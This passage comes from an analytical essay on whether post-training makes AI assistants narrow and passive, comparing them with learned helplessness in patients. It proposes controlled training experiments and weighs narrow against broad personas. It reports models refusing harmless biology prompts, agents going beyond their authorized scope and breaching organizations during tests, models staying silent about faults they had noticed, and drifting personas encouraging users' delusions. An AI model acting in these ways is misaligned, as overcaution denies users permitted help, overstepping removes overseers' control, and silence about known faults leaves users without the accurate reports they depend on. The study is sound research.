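The three explanations for patients' apathy have rough equivalents here. Post-training may have caused the silence, the base model may already have had the habit, or the comparison may be misleading because researchers see only some of the answers and versions. Testing the base model and then each post-trained version can help separate the first two. If reports of the time zone fault fall from 60 to 20 between two stages, but the model still identifies the fault just as often when asked, the later stage probably suppressed the reports. If the base model reported the fault just as rarely,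 the habit probably came from its original training text, in which many programmers fix a test and say nothing more.

The base model is the hardest to test fairly because it does not take part in conversations. Researchers would have to give it text to continue, such as an unfinished code review, and the change of format could alter the result. Comparing successive post-trained versions avoids this problem because they can all answer the same request.

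Even so, each stage changes many things at once. Researchers could do better by making several copies of one model and randomly assigning each copy to one of two sets of training examples. The sets would be identical except that in one the assistant mentions nearby problems. Hospital researchers could never start with identical patients. Each set would need more than one copy because training involves some chance. Using only one copy per set would repeat the weakness of Langer and Rodin's nursing home study, which compared only two floors.

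Explicit permission is a useful control. If it restores the behaviour, the model has not lost the ability, but it may still depend on permission, as the men in Wing and Freudenberg's workshop depended on encouragement, or it may simply be obeying a new instruction. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving a broader invitation, such as "use your judgement about what I need to know", and checking whether the model keeps reporting faults in later tasks without a repeated invitation. If it reports a fault only when the user asks about that exact fault, the narrowing is more serious.

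### A narrow persona or a broader one

Predictability is the main argument for a narrow persona. Lu and colleagues found that instructions to adopt a harmful character made their models give harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time. When models drifted from the default persona without such instructions, they sometimes encouraged a user's delusions or isolation. In two of the models, the researchers then kept activations from moving too far from the assistant persona. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss of performance on four standard tests.

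Those tests covered instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None measured initiative or variety, so the restriction could have reduced both without anyone noticing. Prison research had the same gap when psychologists tested memory and dexterity but could say little about dependence.

Some products also do not need breadth. A bank's assistant that checks balances can do its job without opinions about poetry, and users may prefer one that never surprises them. Anthropic says in its constitution that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it.

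The constitution is nevertheless the best-known case for a broader persona. Anthropic replaced an earlier version with it in January 2026, partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, describes a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few absolute bans, such as on helping with biological weapons.

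Askell and colleagues also worry about the wider effects of training a model on a narrow rule. If developers train it to recommend professional help whenever a user mentions feelings, even when this doesn't help the user, it may learn more generally to protect itself at the user's expense. This is plausible, and it would explain how one kind of training could produce several signs of narrowing. But the constitution describes Anthropic's intentions and is not evidence of how Claude behaves. A few months after the constitution was published, *RefusalBench* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology prompts at a very high rate.

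Incidents in 2026 are strong evidence against any general claim that assistants have become passive, because the models involved showed ample initiative in pursuing their tasks. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that a model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that another developer's models had also gone beyond their intended limits.

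The agents in these incidents could still be narrow in another sense. An agent might pursue its assigned goal far beyond its authority and never mention a problem outside that goal. The incidents alone are not enough to establish whether any of these agents fits that description.

Developers should be careful about training an assistant to take more initiative. In the booking example, suppose new training examples raise the number of answers that report the time zone fault from 20 in 100 to 70, but also raise the number of unauthorized changes from 2 to 15. A clinic could reasonably prefer the earlier assistant, which reports less, and ask it about other faults when needed.
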